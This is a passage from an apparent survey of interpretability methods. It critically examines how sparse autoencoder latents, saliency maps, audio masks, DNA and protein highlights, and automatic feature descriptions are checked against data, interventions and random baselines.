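To estimate how often the problem occurs, the researchers checked the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose marked patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. Such latents were rare before the ninth layer and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. The figure is rough because the judgement is subjective and the sample is small. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because training pushes this type of SAE's first latents towards the broadest patterns, and later ones could behave differently.

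This could make automatic descriptions seriously wrong. A program that cropped the photo around the floor and passed the crop to CLIP, as SemanticLens does with a transformer's activation maps, would probably name the latent "floor". If the program used attribution to choose the crop, the crop might include the pills.

### Two latents in the same place

Marking the right part of an image doesn't establish what the latent responds to there. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of latents that are active on nearly the same photos and patches but have different meanings. For example, one latent responds to the presence of a pattern and the other to how dense it is.

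To tell them apart, they change one latent and draw the result. If a patch has the vector h, and a latent has the value z and the decoder direction w, the new vector is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen it. In the two-number example of an SAE, the vector was (2, 1), and latent C had the value 2.2 and the direction (0.8, 0.6). Setting γ to 0 subtracts 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32) from the vector and leaves (0.24, −0.32), the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Keeping this part prevents the SAE's errors from showing up as changes in the picture.

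Gu and colleagues edit only the patches that hold most of the latent's activation. A separate network, trained to turn patch vectors back into images, then generates the edited image. If the spots on a bird's wing become sparser as γ falls, the latent probably relates to density.

They measured how much these pictures help by giving different kinds of evidence about a latent to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that also accepts images. It then had to say which of two new photos would activate the latent more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results, in per cent, for latents from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2:

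| Evidence about the latent | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| High-activation photos | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High-activation photos and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High- and low-activation photos | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

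The edited images improved the predictions by one or two points for birds and cars, where the latents represent fine distinctions. On ImageNet they made the predictions worse, although they helped by about half a point with latents from another network, SigLIP 2. Photos with low activation helped much more and are far easier to produce. A tool that shows only the strongest examples, as SAEfarer does by default, could therefore become more useful just by adding some weak ones.

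The edited images also depend on the network that generates them. If dense spots usually appear with darker feathers in its training photos, the network may darken the feathers when it adds spots, and the viewer can't tell which change came from the latent.

Gu and colleagues left out latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background. That makes sense for a study of birds and cars, but it would probably have excluded a latent like "Despair". The results therefore don't show whether edited images would help with the latents whose marks are most misleading.

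## How does linking work for records, sound and biological sequences?

Readers can check a feature against the original data only if they recognise what the software has marked. Almost anyone can see that a patch of floor has little to do with despair, but with some data readers need specialist knowledge, headphones or a database.

| Data | Smallest unit a person can interpret | How software marks it | What the reader needs |
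|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | One entry, such as a drug | Lists it in a removal set | Medical knowledge |
| Sound | A short stretch of sound | Masks everything else and plays the result | Usually just hearing |
| DNA | A stretch of letters long enough to look up | Shades the letters | A specialist and a database |
| Proteins | One amino acid | Colours it in the sequence and in the folded shape | A specialist and a database |

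### Drugs that predict a hospital admission

When an emergency department admits a patient, preparing a hospital bed takes about two hours, during which the patient occupies an emergency bed that somebody else could use. Krause and colleagues worked for a year with a doctor and a machine learning expert from NYU Langone Medical Center to predict admissions earlier. They used drug orders, the earliest recorded sign of whether a patient will be admitted.

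Their first data set covered 5,980 patients, with a present-or-absent feature for each of 398 drugs. The hospital had admitted 28% of the patients. They trained several models on 1,196 patients, tested them on the rest, and chose a small neural network with a test AUC of 0.80. A version of Rivelo's search then found a removal set for each patient, and the interface grouped patients with the same set.

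A doctor could immediately interpret many of these groups. The antibiotic vancomycin explained the predictions for 185 patients, and the hospital had admitted 136 of them. Ibuprofen explained the predictions for 231 patients, and the hospital had admitted only 13 of them, probably because their pain had a harmless cause. But sodium chloride, the salt solution in a drip, explained the largest group, with 313 patients. Staff use it to hydrate patients and to deliver other drugs, so it is a weak sign of how ill someone is. The hospital had admitted 99 of these patients, close to the overall admission rate.

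To find out why patients with the same removal set had different outcomes, the experts compared the patients' drugs in a matrix with a row for each distinct combination and a column for each drug. The network predicted discharge for patients who had received only sodium chloride and admission for those who had received it with other drugs.

Another group, of 103 patients, had received diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast medium given before a scan, and the hospital had admitted 31 of them. The doctor could explain the mixed outcomes: admission depended on the scan result, which the data didn't include. In a third group, 25 patients had received the same two drugs for lung disease and nothing else. The hospital had admitted seven of them, so no classifier given only the drug list could predict all 25 outcomes correctly.

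The matrix shows less of what the features mean than Rivelo's text panel does. Opening a doctor review in Rivelo could reveal a "not" that was missing from the vector, but a row in the matrix contains only the vector's own values, so the doctor reading it had to supply the missing context.

Krause and colleagues then gathered a larger data set of 154,580 patients that also included diagnoses. Without the diagnoses, the best test AUC was only 0.68. A likely reason, visible in the interface, was that about half the patients had no recorded drugs, and the hospital had admitted over 11,000 of these. The team suspected a recording error. The first data set had no such patients, and removing them from the second brought the AUC back to 0.80.

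Adding diagnoses and including every patient raised the AUC to 0.88, but nearly all the removal sets now consisted of diagnoses such as sepsis. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient when they make the final diagnosis, so a prediction based on it would come too late to be useful. The team preferred the less accurate model that used only drugs.

These examples show a doctor recognising both sensible and suspicious explanations. However, the doctor and the machine learning expert helped develop the interface and co-wrote the paper, so it's unclear how well other doctors would do.

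### Why a marked spectrogram has to be heard

A sound recording is a list of thousands of numbers per second, which nobody can read. Classifiers usually receive a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness for loudness. Software can mark parts of a spectrogram as it would parts of a photo. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), many audio explanations are still visual or numerical. But few people can tell from a bright patch whether a sound is a bark or a slammed door, so they need to hear it.

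Converting the marked patch back into sound is difficult because the classifier's input lacks some of the recording's information. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short slices and calculates the strength and phase of each frequency in each slice. Phase is the wave's position in its cycle. Many classifiers use a mel spectrogram, which omits the phase and merges neighbouring frequencies into bands. If a band stores only the total strength of two frequencies, strengths of 3 and 1 give the same value as 2 and 2, so software can't recover the original strengths from the total.

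*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) presents L-MAC, which avoids this problem by marking the full spectrogram from before the merging. A second network, the decoder, uses the classifier's activations to produce a mask that keeps some parts of the spectrogram and removes others. L-MAC then combines the remaining parts with the original recording's phase and converts the result back into sound.

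The decoder learns by minimising

loss = λ₁L(kept sound) − λ₂L(removed sound) + R

L is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to the label it originally predicted. The first two terms therefore favour masks that keep the evidence for that label and leave little of it in the removed sound. R penalises large masks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms. L uses the classifier's own label even when it is wrong, so if the classifier mistook a door for a dog, the mask should pick out the parts of the sound that led it to predict a dog.

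Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on a classifier for 50 kinds of everyday sounds. When they mixed two recordings, the classifier gave the sound L-MAC extracted the same label as the mixture 81% of the time. They report that the labels matched only 42% of the time for recordings like those in training, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the classifier's confidence fell by about 1% on average.

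*AnomSep* (2026) points out that methods like L-MAC can't guarantee that the classifier will repeat its prediction on the extracted sound. AnomSep detects unusual sounds and calculates its anomaly score directly from the audio that the listener hears.

Masking also changes a recording in ways a listener may not expect. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers on 1,100 clips. When a whole spectrogram was replaced with zeros, two classifiers scored "silence" highest and the third scored "music" highest. When it was replaced with random noise, the top labels were "white noise" and "static".

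Partial masks can also change the scores of classes other than the one being tracked. Suppose a fully masked clip scores 0 for both "dog" and "music", and the original scores 10 for "dog" and 0 for "music". If a half-masked version scores 4 and 3, it has moved 4 units towards the original and 3 units sideways. The sideways part is 60% of the total distance of 5, and a method that tracks only "dog" misses it. García-Peguinho and colleagues found average sideways shares of 41% to 77%, depending on the classifier and type of mask. Some of this may be genuine, because half a recording can sound like something else. But L-MAC also replaces removed sound with zeros, so its results may partly reflect how the classifier responds to silence.

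Paissan and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate how well each extracted sound matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted label, while paying attention to audio quality. On five new mixtures, L-MAC scored 64.0 out of 100, compared with 50.8 for an older method. A version tuned for better sound quality scored 66.7, but the classifier repeated its label on only 70% of that version's extracts, compared with 81% for the original. The listeners had seen the label, so they may have preferred a clean example of the labelled sound whether or not the classifier had relied on it.

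Listening to the snippets that activate a latent can correct a poor description of it. *AudioSAE* (2026) plots latents' values over time above the spectrogram. One latent activates on the sound "ba", but its automatic description was "a man is speaking". Someone who played several of the snippets would probably notice the repeated syllable. Other sounds, such as heartbeats, may require a trained listener.

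### Shading the letters of DNA

A DNA sequence is easy to display as text because its units are written as the letters A, C, G and T, but the text means nothing to most readers. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier that takes 1,500 letters and predicts the organism's superkingdom, phylum and genus, three levels of biological classification. Each token has six letters, such as ACTGCC, so each sequence has 250 tokens.

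The explainer is a second network that gives each token a mask value between 0 and 1. A token can't be partly present, so the software multiplies its embedding by the mask value. With a value of 0.25, the embedding (8, 4) becomes (2, 1), which has the same direction but a quarter of the length.

The explainer's training minimises the sum of four terms, with equal weights:

loss = classification + entropy + area + variation

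The classification term is low when the classifier can identify the organism from the masked sequence. The entropy term is low when reversing the mask leaves the classifier nearly undecided between all the labels. The area term discourages masks that keep too much or too little. The variation term adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours long unbroken stretches.

Berman and colleagues tested the explainer on 103,638 sequences. The table shows the percentage for the classifier's balanced accuracy, which counts rare and common groups equally.

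| What the classifier received | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1 | 97.4 | 71.7 |
| Masked sequence | 98.4 | 95.5 | 69.9 |
| Reversed mask | 46.7 | 28.2 | 5.7 |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 40.9 |
| Rounded and reversed | 44.9 | 26.2 | 4.9 |

The original masks barely reduce the accuracy, but they only weaken most tokens. Rounding the mask removes the weaker tokens completely and lowers the accuracy for phylum from 95.5% to 52.6%. The gaps this leaves probably don't cause the drop, because classifying the kept stretches separately and averaging the results gave a similar 49.9%. When a sequence is shown in green and white stretches, the white ones together seem to matter a great deal, though a reader might assume they don't.

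The comparison with reversed masks is also uneven because the rounded masks keep about 67% of the tokens and the reversed ones only 33%. The rounded masks would probably do better even if the explainer chose tokens at random, so random masks of the same sizes would have been a fairer comparison.

Berman and colleagues find their masks easier to interpret than LIME's results, which were scattered across the sequence. The stretches their masks keep average 51 tokens, or about 300 letters. But the training rewarded unbroken stretches, so their length doesn't show that the classifier relies on whole stretches. A doctor could see that a salt solution was an odd reason to admit someone, but even a geneticist would probably not notice that a DNA highlight was 300 letters too far to the right without looking up which genes the letters belong to. Berman and colleagues test the masks only on the classifier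 and don't compare them with known genes.

### Matching protein features to a database

Protein researchers can make this kind of comparison because databases record what many parts of proteins do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and protein language models treat each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 latents for each of the six layers of ESM-2, a protein language model trained to predict hidden amino acids.

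A protein can be shown as a row of letters, one per amino acid, with taller letters where a latent is more active. The same amino acids can also be coloured in the protein's folded shape. Folding brings distant parts of the chain together, so highlighted amino acids that look scattered along the row may form a single cluster in the folded protein.

Simon and Zou then compared the latents with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database. They scored each match by

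F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's active amino acids that have the annotation, and recall is normally the share of annotated amino acids on which the latent is active. One latent activates on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011, so its F1 was 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a whole domain as found if the latent was active anywhere in it, which raised recall and F1 to 1. This is a sensible way to recognise a specific latent, but the database annotation then describes a much larger region than the amino acids on which the latent is active.

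In the best layer, 2,548 latents had an F1 above 0.5 for some annotation, compared with at most 46 of a layer's original 320 activations. Because there are 32 times as many latents as activations, the shares are much closer, at 25% and 14%. The range of annotations is better evidence of improvement, since the latents matched up to 143 kinds and the original activations only 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no latents matched these annotations, although hundreds still responded to single types of amino acid.

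A highlight that disagrees with the database may still be correct. One latent marks a short pattern called a Nudix box, and it was strongly active on a protein with no such annotation in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, did list a Nudix motif for that protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing the annotation. Without a second source, a user couldn't have told whether the latent was wrong or the database was incomplete.

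Gaps in biological annotation are common. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 motifs, or short functional patterns, as of 2025. *RumiFold* (2026) uses Swiss-Prot annotations to label 13.7% of one protein model's latents, against 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. It treats these scores as lower bounds because a missing annotation counts as a mismatch.

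To describe more latents, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee tested whether a protein's local shape predicts where a latent is active (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). In the three layers they report, shape was a statistically significant predictor for 84% to 94% of latents, compared with 42% to 68% for database labels on individual amino acids. But latents are active on only about 1% of amino acids, so a prediction can be significantly better than chance and still be poor, a distinction the researchers also make.

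Language models can also write the descriptions. GPT-5 agents had described all 16,384 latents used in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). This gives users something to read for every highlight, but it doesn't show that every latent has a clear meaning. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, interpreting the latents still relied heavily on experts examining them by hand.

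Even a well-supported label may not apply to new data. One latent for the DNA model Evo 2 had been linked to prophages, which are viral sequences inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tests this latent on other genomes. In some it marked the prophages cleanly, but in others it was active almost everywhere or in the wrong places. A user with a newly sequenced genome and no annotations to compare might not be able to tell whether the latent had marked the prophages correctly.

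## Do the highlighted examples show what a feature responds to and does?

The prophage latent looked reliable until someone tested it on other genomes. A latent's examples can mislead in a similar way, because a tool shows only a few of the inputs that activate the latent, and many tools select those with the strongest activations.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a latent in a news classifier is active on 2,000 articles. In the 200 where it is most active, the highlighted words are about nuclear weapons. In the other 1,800, they are about wars, sieges and border disputes. Someone who reads only the top 20 will call it the nuclear weapons latent. That name fits all 20, but it is wrong for 90% of the articles on which the latent is active.

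SAEfarer shows the highest values by default, but Kerrigan and colleagues also included a plot of the latent's value against the classifier's average probability for each label. For the sports-statistics latent, the probability of "sports" is high at every value, so weak activations at least go with the same prediction as strong ones. The plot wouldn't help much in showing that the invented latent's name was too narrow. Nuclear weapons and border disputes are both world news, so the probability of "world" would probably be high at every value.

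The pattern in the highlighted examples can also depend on which collection of texts is searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit of BERT and often saw a clear pattern. When they searched a different collection, the same unit could show a different, equally clear pattern. They attribute this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of the sentences people could write.

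Sampling from the whole range of activations helps with the first problem. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking automatic descriptions of latents. The tool divides each latent's examples into four groups by activation strength and takes five from each. For the invented latent, about two of the 20 examples would then be about nuclear weapons and the rest about other conflicts. A reader might settle on "armed conflict, most strongly where nuclear weapons are involved", which is much closer to what the latent responds to.

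The wider sample is harder to summarise. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research which found that descriptions written from the strongest examples tend to be concise but incomplete, while those written from a wider sample cover more varied cases. Gu and colleagues' results with low-activation photos also favour the wider sample.

### The cases that never appear in the list

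All the examples a tool shows activated the latent, however the tool sampled them. They can reveal that a latent is active on the wrong inputs, but not that it is inactive on inputs where it should be active.

Checking a latent against a concept requires measuring both precision and recall (also called sensitivity), as Simon and Zou did for protein latents. If 95 of 100 examples sampled from those that activate the latent are about armed conflict, its precision for that concept is about 95%. If the collection contains 5,000 articles about armed conflict and the latent is active on 1,900 of them, its recall is 38%, and the other 3,100 articles never appear among its examples.

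Kim and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 that activates on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It seems to cover every such word except "state", which has its own latent. An expert noticed the gap only by reading the two latents' examples side by side, because each latent's description looked accurate by itself.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases to measure sensitivity without first deciding what the concept is. They take a text on which a latent is active, reword it without changing the meaning, and check whether the latent stays active. In their SAEs for GPT-2, latents that were active at least half the time stayed active on 96% to nearly 100% of paraphrases. Rare latents, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, stayed active on 65% of paraphrases in the smallest SAE and 58.5% in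 the largest.

Chance inflates the figure for the common latents. A latent that is active half the time would be active on about half of all paraphrases even if they had nothing to do with the original. A rare latent would be active on at most about 5% by chance, so 58.5% means that it follows the meaning to some extent. But people train large SAEs mainly to get these rare, specific latents, and a change of wording makes them inactive about four times out of ten.

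The cause is largely the rule that keeps only a fixed number of latents active. Suppose an SAE keeps eight, and the eighth and ninth latents score 1.02 and 1.01. If a paraphrase lowers the eighth latent's score by 0.02, the ninth replaces it, although the evidence for the eighth has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues found that latents closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

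When the SAE could keep 128 latents instead of 32, the average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. With more latents kept, the cutoff falls among weaker scores that lie closer together. The reconstruction error improved, so a developer who chose an SAE by that error alone would choose one whose rare latents are less dependable. Huang and colleagues also trained the SAE to keep the original text's latents ranked above the latents with the closest scores on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

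Some dropouts are correct, since a latent that detects the word "shuttle" should be inactive when the paraphrase uses "spacecraft". Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but their averages don't separate such cases from actual faults.

### From examples to a written description

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so language models usually write the descriptions. A program collects texts on which a latent is highly active, then marks the active tokens or lists each word with its activation. From this, a language model writes a phrase describing what the texts have in common.

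One way to score the phrase is to have a language model use it to predict the feature's activation on each word of some text, without seeing the real values. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Puri and colleagues found that a good score can hide serious problems. In one set of features, the tenth with the best correlation scores did only slightly better than the whole set on two of the researchers' own measures, and worse on a third.

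Their method, FADE, scores four aspects of a description from 0 to 1:

| Score | What the test compares |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on texts that a language model writes from the description, and on random texts |
| Responsiveness | Activations on real texts that contain the described concept, and on real texts that don't |
| Purity | The strongest activations with the concept, to see whether other subjects also cause them |
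| Faithfulness | How often the model writes about the concept with the feature switched off, and with its value changed |

Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula |2p − 1|, where p is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has a higher activation than the text without it. The score is 0.8 if this is true of 90% of pairs and 0 if it is true of half.

One feature shows why the first two tests can give different results. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "years of experience under her belt", but its description was just "belt". The real texts that activated the feature did contain that word, so responsiveness and purity were high. But new texts about belts, written by a language model, barely activated it, so clarity was low. Someone reading the examples beside the description might well have accepted the description.

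Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma 2, and another 1,000 from an SAE for the same layer. These are the averages, including a larger SAE and the descriptions published on Neuronpedia:

| Features | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
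| SAE, 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The SAE's latents are purer than the original units, as expected, but their descriptions have lower clarity. Many descriptions, like "belt", are roughly right but too loose to produce text that activates the latent. The larger SAE does even worse, probably because its latents are narrower and need more exact wording. Puri and colleagues' lead over Neuronpedia is not surprising, because they had used FADE to improve their prompts.

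Giving the language model 50 examples instead of five raised the clarity of SAE descriptions only from 0.56 to 0.60. Adding more strong examples evidently supplies little of what is missing.

DECODE is meant to help researchers tell whether the description or the latent is at fault. For each of 16,384 latents in Gemma 2, it shows descriptions by three language models and three automatic scores for each description. A researcher reads the examples and decides whether the descriptions are adequate. If they aren't, the descriptions may omit a pattern in the spelling or context, or the latent may be noisy, meaning its examples share no pattern.

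Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool. They manually assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 latents, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest. By these labels, 45% to 51% of the latents had good descriptions and 43% to 46% were noisy.

These percentages are uncertain because nearly all of the labels came from the classifier. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's labels with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of the researchers made with help from a language model. The experts' labels had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on the rest.

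When Kim and colleagues used only the automatic scores and their default thresholds, 58% of the noisy latents in the reference set passed as well explained. The threshold was lenient, requiring an average score of only 0.35 when guessing gives 0.5. A stricter threshold might have caught more noisy latents, but it could also have rejected good descriptions.

Human readers can also make mistakes. One expert read the language models' descriptions before the examples and later reversed three decisions. In one case, the description was "missing", and the expert at first found few examples that matched it. On a second reading, the expert found the pattern in phrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the examples first didn't have this problem.

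Testing and revising a description can improve it considerably, and ordinary examples are a good starting point for this. In *From Input to Output*, a language model writes prompts that fit its description of a latent and others that nearly fit but shouldn't activate the latent. It then checks the activations, revises the description and tries again. The description's score combines the share of fitting prompts that activate the latent with the share of near misses that don't.

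Across 100 latents, descriptions written from Neuronpedia's examples scored 82.1% before revision and 91.4% after. Descriptions that started from a scan of single tokens scored 72.7% and 88.5%. The examples therefore gave better first descriptions and kept a small lead after revision, even though the scan could find words that the examples lacked. The near misses would show that a description like "belt" is too broad for its latent.

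### Removing the marked words

A description of a latent can be right in general even if the highlight in one text marks the wrong words. The usual test is to delete the highlighted words and run the model again, as Arras and colleagues did with newsgroup messages. A large drop in the latent's value or the classifier's score suggests the words mattered.

Some of the drop may come from the damage that deleting words does to the text. Suppose a classifier gives a complaint a score of 0.90, and deleting the five highlighted words lowers it to 0.40. If deleting five random words lowers it to 0.70, then almost any deletion could have caused 0.20 of the original 0.50 drop. Only the other 0.30 is evidence that the highlighted words in particular matter. Even this comparison is imperfect, because random words will often be "the" and "of", while highlights tend to fall on nouns and verbs, whose removal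 does more damage to a sentence.

Arras and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing two rankings of the words. Both sets of messages lost the same number of words, so the difference between the two drops is better evidence about the rankings than either drop alone. The result still depends on what replaces the deleted data, as it did for the sound classifiers that labelled a blank spectrogram "silence".

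Retraining the classifier on texts with missing words would make such texts normal inputs, but the test would then apply to the new classifier, which might have learned to rely on other words. Paraphrasing keeps the text natural but changes many things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of one word.

### Adding a few words

The opposite test, inserting a latent's strongest tokens into unrelated text, is most informative for latents named after complex abilities, such as reasoning. Several research groups have reported reasoning latents, which they found by comparing step-by-step solutions to problems with other texts. But these solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let", which could be enough to activate a latent.

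*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests this in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each combination, the researchers selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, then ran the insertion test on the ordinary text.

They measured differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the values. For example, if a latent averages 5 on one set of texts and 2 on another, and the spread is 3, d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

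Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the insertions, depending on the combination, but this range includes small effects. In the main results, 23% to 66% showed a large effect. The selected latents had separated reasoning from ordinary text with an average d of 0.68 to 1.04. Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text shifted their activations by an average of 0.52 to 1.47, so the insertions could have about as much effect as a passage of real reasoning.

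The researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by its strongest reaction. Using the strongest reaction makes a small effect more likely to appear by chance, so the share of latents with a large effect is more reliable.

The language model Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples for 248 of the latents that didn't react. For every one, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but raised the latent above half of its highest value on the original examples, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept it below a twentieth of that value. Many of the latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

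None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning latent, but the standard was very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few failures, and a latent could fail this test but still track reasoning fairly well in ordinary use. The result would mean more if another latent with an accepted meaning had passed the same search. Huang and colleagues also found that rare latents often stop activating when the text is paraphrased, whatever they represent.

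A simple calculation suggests why an SAE might capture cue words better than the rest of the reasoning. Suppose a cue such as "wait" adds 1.0 to a vector in one direction in every passage of reasoning. The rest of the reasoning varies from passage to passage and adds 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. The two parts have the same sum of squares, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. An SAE with one latent per direction that keeps the eight largest values will keep the whole cue but only seven of the other 100 directions.

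The researchers prove a more general version of this argument, though for an idealised SAE. They also point out that reasoning could be spread over many latents, and that their tests of single latents would then miss it.

### Would a random network look just as convincing?

A clear pattern in the examples, or a neat outline on a photo, may not show what a network has learned. One can check by removing the learning and seeing whether the pattern or outline remains.

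In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps of important pixels each time. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed. They still outlined the object even though the network could no longer recognise it. Such a map mostly shows where the edges are in the photo, so a viewer who sees a crisp outline of a dog may wrongly conclude that the network has detected the dog.

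Latents can similarly look like learned concepts when they aren't. In Simon and Zou's protein study, hundreds of latents still responded to single types of amino acid after the model's weights were shuffled. This makes sense because even a random network turns different tokens into different vectors, and an SAE can give a common token its own latent. The examples for such a latent would look consistent. A latent that marks the same word in every snippet is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about that word.

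In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the SAE itself at random values and found that these versions came close to fully trained SAEs on common interpretability tests. Huang and colleagues cite this work as one reason why a low reconstruction error doesn't establish that the latents are good. A score for a set of descriptions is therefore hard to judge without a random baseline's score on the same test. The protein study passes this check for its database annotations, because no latent matched them after the shuffling, and this supports its latents more strongly than well-chosen examples would.

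### What an active latent does

Even a perfect description of what activates a latent doesn't show how the latent affects the output. A language model predicts the next token, so one can test this effect by raising the latent's value and seeing which tokens become more likely. *From Input to Output* compares descriptions of what activates latents in Gemma 2 with descriptions of how those latents affect the output. Both descriptions passed the tests for 215 of 250 latents. For 70.7% of those 215, the two descriptions had different meanings.

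| Relation | Share | Activated by | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The line between the first two rows is a matter of judgement. Going from construction materials to mortar doesn't seem very different from going from tourism to Malibu. The researchers sorted the pairs with help from a language model, and a more generous sorter could move many latents into the first row. Only the 7% in the last row have examples that give almost no idea of the effect.

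A latent can also respond to one thing and promote another without being defective. The word that follows "truck" is seldom "truck", so a latent that is active on trucks and promotes "load" and "freight" is useful for prediction. But it would be a mistake to call it the truck latent and expect that turning it up will make the model write about trucks. FADE's results show the same split. Descriptions written from the tokens a latent promotes scored higher for faithfulness than those written from strong examples (0.29 against 0.21), but lower for clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

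For a classifier, the corresponding test is to change a latent and see how the label scores move. Rankings like SAEfarer's can't replace this test. Suppose a latent for "NASA" and another for "orbit" always have the same value in a collection, but only the "NASA" latent affects the science score. Every ranking computed from that collection must rank the two equally, but setting each to zero in turn would show which one affects the score.

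*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A collection of texts shows how a model behaves only for the combinations of activations that those texts produce. An intervention can create a combination that none of them produces, and the collection then doesn't constrain what the intervention's effect could be.

They recommend estimating the effect from the model's gradients:

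effect ≈ average of (change in the activations × gradient of the output)

If a latent has the value 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit the latent increases, setting the latent to zero should lower the output by about 0.6. One backward pass per text is enough to estimate this effect for any number of latents.

In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent ranked first by a statistical method based on activations barely changed that probability, but switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

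In the broader test of four models, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 91% to 97% of the latents whose removal had some effect, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear prediction from the activations. The linear results are worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. In three of the models, the linear method predicted almost no change for about a third of the latents selected by the statistical ranking, even though the gradient indicated an effect. Nearly all of these latents were never active on the last token, the only one the method used. Averaging over all positions fixed most of these cases, but the predictions were still too large.

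Gradient estimates worked well for small changes and for changes about as large as a latent's highest normal value. At five times that value, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents.

Guo and colleagues say that rankings based on activations are still helpful for finding latents worth a closer look. In a tool like SAEfarer, a user could start with the latents associated with a certain error, estimate their effects from gradients, and then switch off the few that seem to matter. This would give the tool something like the removal tests that Rivelo performs on words.

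Turning a latent up can also push a network into a state that no real text would produce. In the study of reasoning latents, the researchers added each of three candidates to the model's activations at twice its highest normal value. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On competition mathematics, it fell for two of the latents and stayed the same for the third. The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the fall to 13.6%. But even that fall doesn't establish that the latent took part in reasoning, because adding any large vector might disrupt the model. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the fall came from such disruption.

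## Can the original data be recovered from the vector alone?

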